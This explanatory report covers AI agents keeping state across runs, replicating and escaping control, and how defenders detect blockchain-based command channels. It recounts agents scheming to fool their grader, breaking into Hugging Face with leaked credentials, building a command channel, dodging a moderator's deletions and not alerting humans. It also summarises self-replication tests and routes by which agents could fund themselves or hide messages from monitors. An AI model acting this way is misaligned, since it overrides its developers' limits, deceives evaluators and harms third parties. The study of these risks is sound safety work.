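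The agents used the board to plan how to fool the program that graded them. They wrongly believed it would read a record of their actions and reject correct answers reached by cheating. Some hoped to find clues about the grading on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Agents broke into the company's servers the next day, and by that afternoon the attack accounted for roughly 60 percent of the board's traffic. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

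During the attack, agents also built a command-and-control channel much like the dead drops that botnets use. OpenAI reports that a script on the hijacked machines checked a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site every five seconds, ran any new commands, and uploaded the results to the same dataset.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until July 20, a day after an alert about unusual activity in its systems. The company then stopped the tests and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. On July 25 it ended all use and training of the research model behind most of the activity.

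No agent helped expose the board. METR searched its records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

### What the outside review could and could not check

Much of this account comes from three researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices for six days over three visits. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their agreement with OpenAI covered June 26 to July 13, but almost everything they examined dates from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded the messages agents had left during training in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards and investigation.

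OpenAI gave METR about 1.2 million entries from the message board and records of runs by about 1,300 agents. METR traced a sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that its data covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to 13. Agents also exchanged files through other services, which METR thinks carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

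Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught errors in the AI readers' work, expects that others remain, and says it cannot rule out that the model lied. These problems matter less for the message counts than for the explanations of why the agents under study acted as they did, which depend more on how the AI readers chose and summarized examples.

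OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, although METR says the report marks every removal important to its conclusions. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford objected that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI is the main source for the weeks outside METR's window.

### DseWiki, May to July

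DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents that found it had permission to browse the web for their tasks, which were timed research questions. They left answers for one another on the wiki.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents began posting lists of links on May 24 and that a moderator deleted them as spam on June 2. Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week starting June 16. On June 19 they noticed that the moderator was now deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names that started with ZZZ so that the moderator would reach them last. One agent posted a notice telling others which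 page to try if the current one vanished.

Activity dropped to zero on June 22. Agents returned on July 1 and 2 for a last burst of edits on a different subject.

Press accounts of the wiki give totals from more than 15,000 edits to 18,000 messages. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives the higher figure and counts 3,700 names that agents gave themselves over six weeks. That is about five messages per name, which would fit many short runs. But an agent can sign with any name, so the count of names does not establish how many agents there were.

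### How outsiders found the wiki, and what OpenAI confirmed

The moderator had treated the posts as spam. Researchers recognized them as the work of AI agents only in late August, when Sydney Von Arx, who heads the nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for traces of agents. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to list kinds of website that agents might be able to write to, and checked the suggestions. The software behind DseWiki was second on one of its lists.

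Their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, written with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, came out on September 4. The researchers could rebuild the pages the moderator had deleted because the wiki's edit history still contained them. An ordinary website can keep a record for investigators much as a blockchain does, although its owner could erase the history too.

Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* presents evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half of them used names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees had visited the wiki repeatedly. The employee visits are stronger evidence than the names or the Microsoft traffic,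 which are weak on their own because anyone can choose a name or rent a Microsoft server.

Soon afterward, OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident", called it a case of misalignment (the system had not followed human intentions), and conceded that it had not disclosed the incident publicly. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but did not say when. OpenAI did not say what it had known or when it had learned of it, so the dates and totals come from the outside researchers, who published their data for others to check.

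The reason for the sudden stop on June 22 is less certain. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. Nolan reports that the activity ended after visitors from OpenAI addresses came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had noticed and intervened. But Seetharaman and Satter place the employees' visits after the episode. Visits before the stop would be good evidence of an intervention, while later visits might only show that OpenAI was investigating. Whatever the cause, the agents returned nine days later.

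### Further sites found in September and October

Within hours of the report's release, volunteers were finding more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. The volunteers' group, Swarmchasers, soon linked at least 14 websites to probable agent activity, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, often only a handful of posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. For most sites, the volunteers could read the agents' posts but could not tell which company ran the agents.

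*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes several of these sites. Agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help one another. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages, many about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University held a log of agents' queries to a crime database and one person's access key.

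On October 5 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that Wikimedia discovered this itself and that the attack failed.

These finds make it unlikely that DseWiki was an isolated case. They are weak evidence of how common such behavior is, because the searchers looked for agents resembling those they already knew about. Agents that came from another company or chose plainer names would have been harder to spot.

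### State passed from one run to another

These incidents are strong evidence that agents can use a persistence channel to keep state. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the main board, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself there. PHASEONE10841 was running low on budget, so it posted an encoded file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent read the file, skipped work listed as done, and went on to direct hundreds of other agents.

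Agents also seem to have kept backup notes on the board in case their computing environment reset, which happened to many of them without warning. After July 13, another group of agents found the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier group had devised. On DseWiki, agents left instructions for whoever came next, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*.

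The most serious case came on July 19. OpenAI reports that agents running on a different research model found a few small files, containing signing keys and code, that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the repository. Nobody had told the later agents where to look. The files spared them most of the work of regaining administrator access to the server, which the earlier agents had obtained about a week before.

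Agents found one another's notes surprisingly easily. In the repository, their tasks led them to search a server they all shared. It is harder to explain why they chose DseWiki from the millions of sites on the web. A commenter on *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* suggested that each agent had separately searched for the same kind of site and that DseWiki came up early in the search. Willison thought the model might have learned about that particular wiki in training. Nobody has confirmed either explanation, but both would let copies of one model arrive at the same place without prior arrangement. Investigators can also use a model's suggestions to find such sites. Kimi K3's suggestions led the researchers to the right kind of wiki, even though it is a different company's model.

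Training can also carry behavior from old runs into new ones without any stored notes. The research model behind most of the July activity had trained during the weeks when the first board existed. OpenAI's later review found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the model more likely to think of a message board during the tests. Emptying the server on July 6 deleted the messages but did not change the model's tendency to look for such a board. To address that, a developer would have to retrain the model or stop using it.

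### Coordination among hundreds of agents

On the main board, agents worked out ways to assign tasks and to pause or object to actions. Hundreds of them worked on shared projects for days at a time. METR thinks they achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even in a very long run. Coordination sometimes failed. In one case, an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

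Anyone on the board could post under any name, a problem that peer-to-peer botnets solve with signed commands. On July 13, one agent set off an unwanted action by accidentally posting as another. Agents then began to sign important messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys for checking their signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

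A message on the board could spread through the group within hours. METR counted 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, and more than 90 percent of them joined the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or questioned whether it was ethical, but they usually took part anyway. The board is a sensible target for defenders because an agent that never found it could not receive the stolen credentials or join the attack.

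### Did any agent survive being shut down?

Nothing in these accounts suggests that an agent kept running after its run had ended. Agents did resist the deletion of their messages, and comparing the interruptions shows how different the two are:

| Date in 2026 | Interruption | What the agents did afterward |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | A moderator deleted their pages on DseWiki | Posted far more from June 16 |
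| About June 19 | The moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order | Made backup copies |
| June 22 | Unexplained; OpenAI may have ended the runs | Stopped, apart from two days in July |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI replaced the package repository with an empty one | Started new boards within about 20 hours of the tests' restart |
| July 12 | A large share of the runs ended at once | Sent far fewer messages; the attack faded |

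Removing messages delayed the agents only briefly. Activity fell sharply when the runs stopped, and it recovered only when OpenAI started new runs or, in early July, when more agents reached the wiki. Two of the five interruptions have no confirmed cause, but no case in the table contradicts this pattern.

Some agents tried to learn when their runs would end. On DseWiki, they set up regular signals whose absence would show that a run had stopped. Seetharaman and Satter also report messages about preserving communications after a shutdown. In both cases the agents were trying to keep information available to others, a more modest aim than keeping themselves running.

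A few agents did leave scripts that kept running after the agents stopped. The grading program ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so agents could not watch it themselves. Some set up a small program to detect the grading and post what it found to the board. One of these programs revealed part of the command that started the grader. The script on Hugging Face's machines could also have kept checking for commands after the agents stopped. None of these scripts contained a model, so they could do only what an agent had written into them, which makes them closer to ordinary malware than to a surviving agent.

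In the July tests, some agents gave up their own runs. To learn how the system worked, agents on the board recruited others that were low on budget to try experiments that might crash them. One agent agreed to try an action that others hoped would reset its environment and promised to report back, but was not heard from again. METR found that several agents reasoned that their own chance of success was near zero, so the information was worth more to the group. These cases give little support to the idea that an agent will always try to preserve itself. They also suggest that a group can keep pursuing a goal as its members come and go, provided that somebody keeps starting new agents.

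One commenter on *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* asked whether agents had copied their weights to another server, but offered no evidence that they had. Such a copy could have run beyond OpenAI's control.

### Would a ledger have helped these agents?

All the channels named in these accounts were ordinary services: a company's package repository, wikis, text-sharing sites, datasets on Hugging Face, and a file-storage account that agents accessed with exposed credentials. None was a blockchain, a distributed hash table or a decentralized relay like Nostr's. The closest example comes from Seetharaman and Satter, who report that agents on DseWiki discussed using Tor, which does not store messages.

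An agent may still have used a ledger. The search that led to DseWiki began with a list of ordinary web software, and the volunteers then looked for similar posts on other websites. Both searches could easily have missed an agent's note in a smart contract.

The incidents may show that agents will use any channel they can reach. When OpenAI emptied the repository, agents switched from leaving messages in files to putting them in folder names. Others tried one website after another. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, predicts that more capable agents will increasingly find ways to create their own communication systems. If developers close the easy channels, agents may turn to less convenient ones, such as ledgers.

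A forum comment in *Expertium's Shortform* argues that agents might eventually find it easier to hide messages inside innocent-looking text if developers keep closing message boards. The commenter thinks automated monitoring during training makes this more likely than occasional action by people would, but does not consider it an urgent worry. An agent trying to avoid attention would have some reason to prefer hidden text to a ledger anyone can read, such as a blockchain.

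The other reading is that ordinary services already work well enough. The repository was free, needed no new account, and was fast enough for a group of agents to plan an attack together. Its owner could have deleted everything, but nobody did for two weeks in July. The wiki lasted almost six weeks even though a moderator was removing pages.

A blockchain would have been a worse place for most of this traffic. At the $1.37 per update that the North Korean hackers paid in 2025, the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages would have cost about $86,000. At the price that Qrator Labs gives for commands on Polygon, they would have cost only $420 to $630, but every agent that posted would still have needed access to a funded account. The files, even packed without waste, would have filled every Bitcoin block for about six hours.

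The second reading fits the evidence better so far. The agents mostly needed to reach other agents running at the same time, often to finish a task before a deadline, and a record that lasts for decades doesn't help with that. The first reading would be more persuasive if an agent had a goal beyond its current task, or had lost several ordinary channels and still had time and money.

The keys that agents recovered on July 19 are the best argument that a permanent record would help agents, since OpenAI could have prevented that episode by clearing the repository sooner. OpenAI could not have deleted the keys from a blockchain, but it could still have made them useless by changing the server to reject anything signed with them. Hugging Face did something similar on July 13 when it canceled the stolen credentials. Any agent could still read the credentials on the board, but agents that tried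 them afterward got only an error message.

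## What an agent needs besides a channel

OpenAI supplied the agents on its message board with a model, a computer and money. An agent outside its developer's control would need its own source of all three before any stored notes could help it.

An agent needs a model. It can run its own copy of the weights, or it can pay a company that runs a model and send it each step of its work. The company then does the heavy computing, so the agent's own program can run on a cheap rented server, but the company receives every request and can close the account. An agent with its own copy avoids that dependence, but it needs a computer with costly graphics processors (GPUs) and enough memory to hold the model.

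Somebody has to pay for the resources an agent uses, or the agent has to use other people's machines or accounts without permission. A persistence channel is useful only to an agent that already has a model, a computer, and either money or stolen access.

A ledger can supply some of what the agent needs. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a paper that favors independent AI agents, proposes that blockchains give them an identity separate from any human operator, a wallet, contracts and a reputation based on past work. The wallet may be the most useful, because an agent can use a cryptocurrency wallet with only its private key, whereas a bank would check who its customer is. All of these are payments or small records. A blockchain can record an agent's payment for an hour of computing, but the computing still runs on a machine that somebody owns.

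| Need | What a ledger could supply | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The name of a public model | The weights, or a company that runs the model |
| Computers | A way to pay rent | Machines, electricity and an owner who allows the use or fails to notice it |
| Money | A wallet that no bank can close | Customers, a sponsor or victims |
| State | Short notes, keys and addresses | Space for long logs or weights, which are far too large for a ledger |

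### METR's rogue replication model, 2024

METR described how agents might obtain all of this in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. In its scenario, a developer loses control of a capable model, for example because someone steals the weights. Agents running on that model then acquire money and computing power and use them to run more copies. They spread the copies across hidden clusters of computers, and METR thought it would be impractical for the authorities to shut them all down. The scenario relies much more on hidden machines than on records that nobody can delete.

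METR nevertheless gave testing for this scenario a lower priority. By autumn 2025, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR was working on industry-wide risk assessments, better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control, and ways to measure automated monitoring. Such broad tests can still give some warning of replication, since an agent would need general software and planning skills to replicate.

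Anthropic and OpenAI similarly relaxed their rules on autonomous replication while scores on replication tests were rising. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) recount that Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release.

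### What METR found inside AI companies in 2026

In 2026 METR studied a shorter route, in which an agent never leaves its developer's computers. METR uses the term "rogue deployment", which the forum post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced, for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Inside an AI company, such agents would already be close to the weights, the GPUs and the company's budget. In a 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR noted that Anthropic treats rogue deployment inside the company as a separate danger from a model that copies itself out.

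Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also reports that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

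A "minimal" setup would be very small. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that an agent might obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee it works for, and that an unnoticed setup might run about one copy of an existing frontier model. The agent's likely motive would be to finish a task, since agents often work under a limit on computing power and more of it could help. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

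Copying the weights out would be harder than borrowing computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, while 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. Rein found weaknesses in the monitoring but estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most, because the model would have to take many actions to achieve anything important. Anthropic's best internal models also planned badly, scoring close to chance when METR asked them to tell effective strategies for defeating the monitoring from ineffective ones.

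These results date from early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. They also apply only if the company is investigating. In July, OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own agents until a week after the break-in ended. A rogue deployment may therefore run for some time before a company looks for it, even if the company can then stop it quickly.

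### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

Outside a developer's systems, an agent would have to arrange for itself everything it needs to keep running. *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the skills involved into obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines while avoiding human control. The tasks range from making a bitcoin transaction to setting up a copy that can then make another copy. AISI ran them in an isolated environment and simulated outside services where it could.

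The best of seven models scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions. A task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of attempts has about an even chance of passing. Every model failed a simulation of the identity check that banks use.

Scores then rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by the summer of 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing and worst at setting up copies and keeping access. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete several steps in a row undetected. An agent with a 60 percent chance at each of four steps, and only one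 try at each, would complete all four about 13 percent of the time.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested several of these steps together. They instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there. They counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered requests. The table shows six of the ten models they tested.

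| Model that ran the agent | Model it copied | Successes when the agent did not refuse | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
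| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The 81 percent figure for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how well it could install another model on a weak server. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, because Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents instead copied an open-weight Qwen model that the researchers had supplied.

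In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and copied itself to three more computers in turn, each of which attacked the next. The four machines were on three continents, and the sequence ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help before the researchers stopped it. In some of the other experiments, agents worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine, so they did not need a secret store of weights.

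The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software, login details stored where a real website would rarely keep them, and GPUs powerful enough for the model. The agents also knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs, which they did not test. Their experiment is good evidence that agents can carry out the technical steps, but it does not show how many real computers those steps would work on.

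*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a review, called the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. Of two studies from 2025, it took RepliBench as weak evidence against the ability and an experiment by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for it. In that experiment, an open-weight model copied itself in 70 percent of trials, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target. The review found that neither study showed sustained replication despite realistic obstacles, such as the need to acquire resources and evade detection. The Palisade experiment added the break-in and the chain of copies, but it too left out most of those obstacles.

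### Whether agents try to copy themselves

An agent that can copy itself when told to may never do so without being told. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt by the end of 2025. However, Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when researchers gave them access to a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure.

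*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two tests of this sort. In one, an agent has to balance the workload of a service that runs AI models. In the other, an automated process keeps shutting down services to reclaim resources. Starting another copy of itself can be a sensible response in either test, so an attempt is weak evidence that the agent would try to escape human control, but better evidence that replication could begin as a side effect of ordinary work.

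Agents have since overstepped the limits of a test without being told to, including at AISI. On July 28, 2026, AISI discovered that agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. Attacking outsiders differs from copying a model, but the incident makes it harder to rely on agents to stay within their instructions.

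### Agents that pay for their own computing

Some developers are trying to build agents that need no sponsor. In February 2026, TBPN Digest described Automaton, an open-source program by Sigil Wen. It gives an AI model a cryptocurrency wallet and lets it rent computers, buy domain names and pay for its own model use without a person approving each purchase. According to Bankless, the program regularly checks its balance, spends less when money is short, and stops when the balance reaches zero.

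Automaton depends on servers that people control, although the same description reads "No human operator required". It buys computing through a service called Conway Cloud, and its creator, Sigil, announced buying more servers for that service. Whoever controls those servers can disconnect every agent on them, however much money the agents have. Because the program is open-source, other people could adapt it to run elsewhere, but they would also need a host.

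Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyze such systems more generally. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human involvement. They expect agents to approach this in four stages:

| Stage | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, while a person supplies accounts and computing | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
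| 2 | Earn enough to pay its costs | Its host shuts it down or closes its account |
| 3 | Start copies on other hosts and pass its state to them | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Change its own methods and code as conditions change | No single organization, in principle |

An agent reaches the second stage when it can expect to earn at least as much as it spends:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

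An agent pays for computing whether or not its work succeeds, so the cost of failed attempts matters. Qu and colleagues cite, as one example, a LinkedIn post in which an agent's maker reports that the agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Air and colleagues put the rent of a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. The $200 would cover the rent only at the low end of that range, leaving little for other costs.

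The third stage requires new copies to start faster than defenders remove them. According to the Palisade paper, copying took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to detect an intruder. At those rates, copying would easily outpace removal, provided that the agent could always find another suitable machine and that defenders removed each copy separately. But a cloud company that recognized one copy could look for similar accounts and close all of them the same afternoon.

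### Has any agent supported itself?

No independent evidence shows that an agent has covered its costs for a sustained period without human help. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to appear soon, but they acknowledge that no complete one exists yet and that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods.

Some of the claims come from people with a commercial interest in them. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* says that an agent that earns its living already exists, but its example is Sovra, a cartoonist agent that EigenCloud built. Spore.fun, the experiment with agents on decentralized computing, has had more outside attention. Its agents issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay for their upkeep and create successor agents. A study of the system, cited in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, documented both survival and extinction under market pressure. But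 income from tokens depends on speculators, and Qu and colleagues point out that agents with only one source of income are vulnerable to a change in a platform's rules.

Other attempts to earn money went badly. An anonymous blog written in the voice of an AI agent, samiopenlife, reports spending $2,370 in 79 days and earning $50. Platforms suspended its accounts or limited its posts, and one marketplace rejected all its bids for work. Nobody has verified the story. In a controlled test, according to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, four days of internet access and an instruction to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs.

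Four days is a short time to start a business, and newer models might do better. METR found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks if the results were easy to check, so skill at well-defined work is probably not the main obstacle. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment. To get paying customers, an agent has to decide what to sell, win customers' trust, and keep accounts on platforms that may not allow AI agents.

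Crime could remove some of these obstacles. An agent using a stolen account pays no rent until the owner notices, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximize revenue may discover that illegal work pays better. But victims would have a reason to report the agent, and it would have to replace each account or machine that an owner recovered.

### Can a determined agent always find another host?

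Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies, platforms and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot prevent them entirely. An agent could divide its work among several providers and countries, so no single refusal would stop it. It could also keep its money in a wallet that no bank controls. Open-weight models strengthen this argument, because their publishers cannot recall them and users can train away their safety restrictions. Air and colleagues add that the smaller models in their experiment should fit on consumer hardware, which is much more common than data-center equipment. They write that there is "no single off switch" once agents spread across many owners' machines.

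*Agent Inheritance Protocol* makes the stronger claim that nobody could stop an agent that keeps its private keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. The agent could create its keys there and hide them from everyone, including the person who launched it. The claim does not follow, because the hardware protects the keys from inspection but does not prevent the owner from turning off the machine.

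The opposing view is that computing is visible, costly and controllable. A model needs specialized chips that somebody owns and powers, and rent for them must be paid repeatedly. Installing a copy can involve a large file transfer followed by unusual GPU activity. Air and colleagues list both as warning signs but caution that legitimate AI work produces them too. They also note that only a small share of internet-reachable servers have suitable GPUs.

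Both arguments are partly right. An open-weight agent on scattered machines would have no single off switch, but CrowdStrike disrupted the Glassworm botnet, which had none either, by attacking all its known channels at the same time. Visibility helps only if somebody is looking, and the owner of a hijacked computer may not be. Control over computing is strongest for the leading commercial models, whose weights remain with their developers and a few partners, and weakest for small open-weight models on forgotten machines.

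An agent's survival therefore depends largely on what it can still do after it loses access to a leading model. If the best model it can run itself is too weak to earn money or break into new machines, losing one account may shut it down within weeks. Changing hosts becomes practical if a small model is good enough at these tasks. The Palisade results give some support for this, since Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 at 33 percent, although the GPT agents had a larger model to install. But that test measured break-ins to easy targets, and an agent that had to support itself financially would also need the judgment about money and risk that even leading models lacked in early 2026.

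## Detecting and blocking traffic to decentralized networks

Defenders can often keep a computer from reading an entry on a public blockchain, even though they cannot delete the entry. The two hacking groups that Google described in October 2025, UNC5142 and North Korea's UNC5342, stored malware or its instructions on blockchains that anyone can use. Both groups reached those blockchains through companies that can refuse them service, which Kojusner and colleagues described as "using permissioned services to interact with permissionless blockchains".

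Both groups reached the blockchain through companies' servers. UNC5142's script used an RPC gateway, which passes a request to a blockchain node almost unchanged. UNC5342's malware used lookup services, which read the chain and return the result in a simpler form. Several of these services belonged to block explorers, which are websites for searching a blockchain's records. In both cases, the request crosses the victim's network before reaching the company's servers, so the network's owner and the company can each log or block it.

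Other organizations can step in at different points, and they see different things:

| Who can act | What they can see | What they can stop | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's network team | Which computer contacted which gateway | Requests from the company's own computers | Staff who use wallets or build blockchain software need an exemption |
| A gateway company | Who sent a request, for which contract, and the reply | Requests for a reported contract, or from one customer | A customer can lose access by mistake |
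| A block explorer | Every public entry and update | Very little, unless it also answers lookups from software | A wrong label can harm an honest project |
| A storage gateway | Which file a user requests | Downloads of a listed file through that gateway | A wrongly listed file becomes harder to reach |
| A relay operator | Posts and the keys that signed them | Storage and delivery by that relay | A user refused by mistake has to move |
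| A software registry | A package's code and its publisher's account | New downloads of a malicious package | Projects that depend on a removed package may stop working |

### Company networks

Haynes (2026) argues in *The Unkillable C2* that most computers in a business have no reason to contact a blockchain gateway, so a request from the accounting department is worth investigating. A network team can log such requests or block the gateways altogether, without knowing which contracts are malicious or waiting for a gateway company to help. Kojusner and colleagues point out that companies managing their employees' Chrome browsers can block the web addresses of known blockchain nodes.

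Traffic to blockchain gateways is easy to detect and block in a company where nobody uses cryptocurrency. Elsewhere, wallets and other blockchain software have ordinary reasons to contact the same gateways that an agent would use. The security company Netskope warns that rules based only on the destination "drown in false positives". Unless the network team decrypts staff traffic, it can see the gateway's name but not which contract was requested.

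Security companies therefore look for a second sign. Elastic's *Potential Etherhiding C2 via Blockchain Connection* (2026), a detection rule for Apple computers, raises an alarm when a program that runs scripts contacts a gateway and then changes a script file within 15 seconds. Elastic rates the rule's noise as low but lists wallets, blockchain development and digital collectible marketplaces as possible causes of false alarms. Elastic warns that false alarms are likely with its broader rule, *Connection to Commonly Abused Web Services*, which covers legitimate sites that attackers often use.

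Netskope relies too heavily on the type of program making a lookup. According to its guide, a lookup by a program other than a browser confirms malware, while the same lookup by a browser or wallet is harmless. However, blockchain developers run scripts that make such lookups as part of their work, and in the fake-update attacks, the victim's own browser reads the contract. The guide's list of malware includes the script that UNC5142 used for this.

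Trend Micro's *Smart Contracts for C&C* describes such an attack from May 2026. An employee visited a legitimate Swiss leisure website that attackers had hijacked and followed the instructions in a fake "I'm not a robot" check, which put two data-stealing programs on the computer. The hijacked page had read a contract on a test network, a practice version of a blockchain where the currency has no value. Trend Micro advises companies to block the gateway to that network. It also provides a search for browsers that have contacted the gateway, though it accepts that this will flag some blockchain developers. Few other employees need a test network, so the block disrupts almost no work at a typical company.

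However, the analysts found this infection through an alert about suspicious behavior on the employee's computer. By then the browser had read the contract and the malware was running. A block on the gateway would have stopped the attack earlier, but only if it had already been in place.

None of these publications gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Elastic uses the label "low" without giving a number. Unit 42 reports 29,000 detections for the Aeternum botnet but not how many infections its product missed. A network team would have to test a rule on its own traffic before letting it block anything automatically.

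### Gateway companies

A gateway company receives the contract's address with each request, so it can block requests for one malicious contract and continue to serve all others. When Google contacted the companies whose lookup services UNC5342 was using, some acted quickly, but several others had not responded by the time Google published its report. In that report, Kojusner and colleagues don't identify which companies acted or give any numbers or response times, so it is unclear how much of the malware's access the cooperative companies cut off. The malware queried several services at the same time, probably so that it would still work if one failed.

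In 2023 Guardio asked why Binance did not refuse requests for contracts that its own explorer had already labeled as malicious. The ClearFake script was reading its contract through a Binance server at the time. Binance could not remove the contract, but it could have refused such requests on its own servers. Code from UNC5142's later campaign, which Magee and colleagues published in 2025, still connected through a public Binance server. Binance may have refused requests for other contracts in the meantime, but the group evidently still found the server useful.

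Gateway companies can refuse requests. MetaMask's *Ethereum JSON-RPC API* lists an error for requests that the service has "intentionally refused", for example because it has banned the customer's account. *Address blacklisted*, a question Egorov posted on the gateway company Alchemy's site, describes a refusal aimed at a particular address, with an error message that gave no reason. Neither example mentions malware, and Alchemy may have had good grounds. But a developer blocked by mistake may learn only that a program has stopped working.

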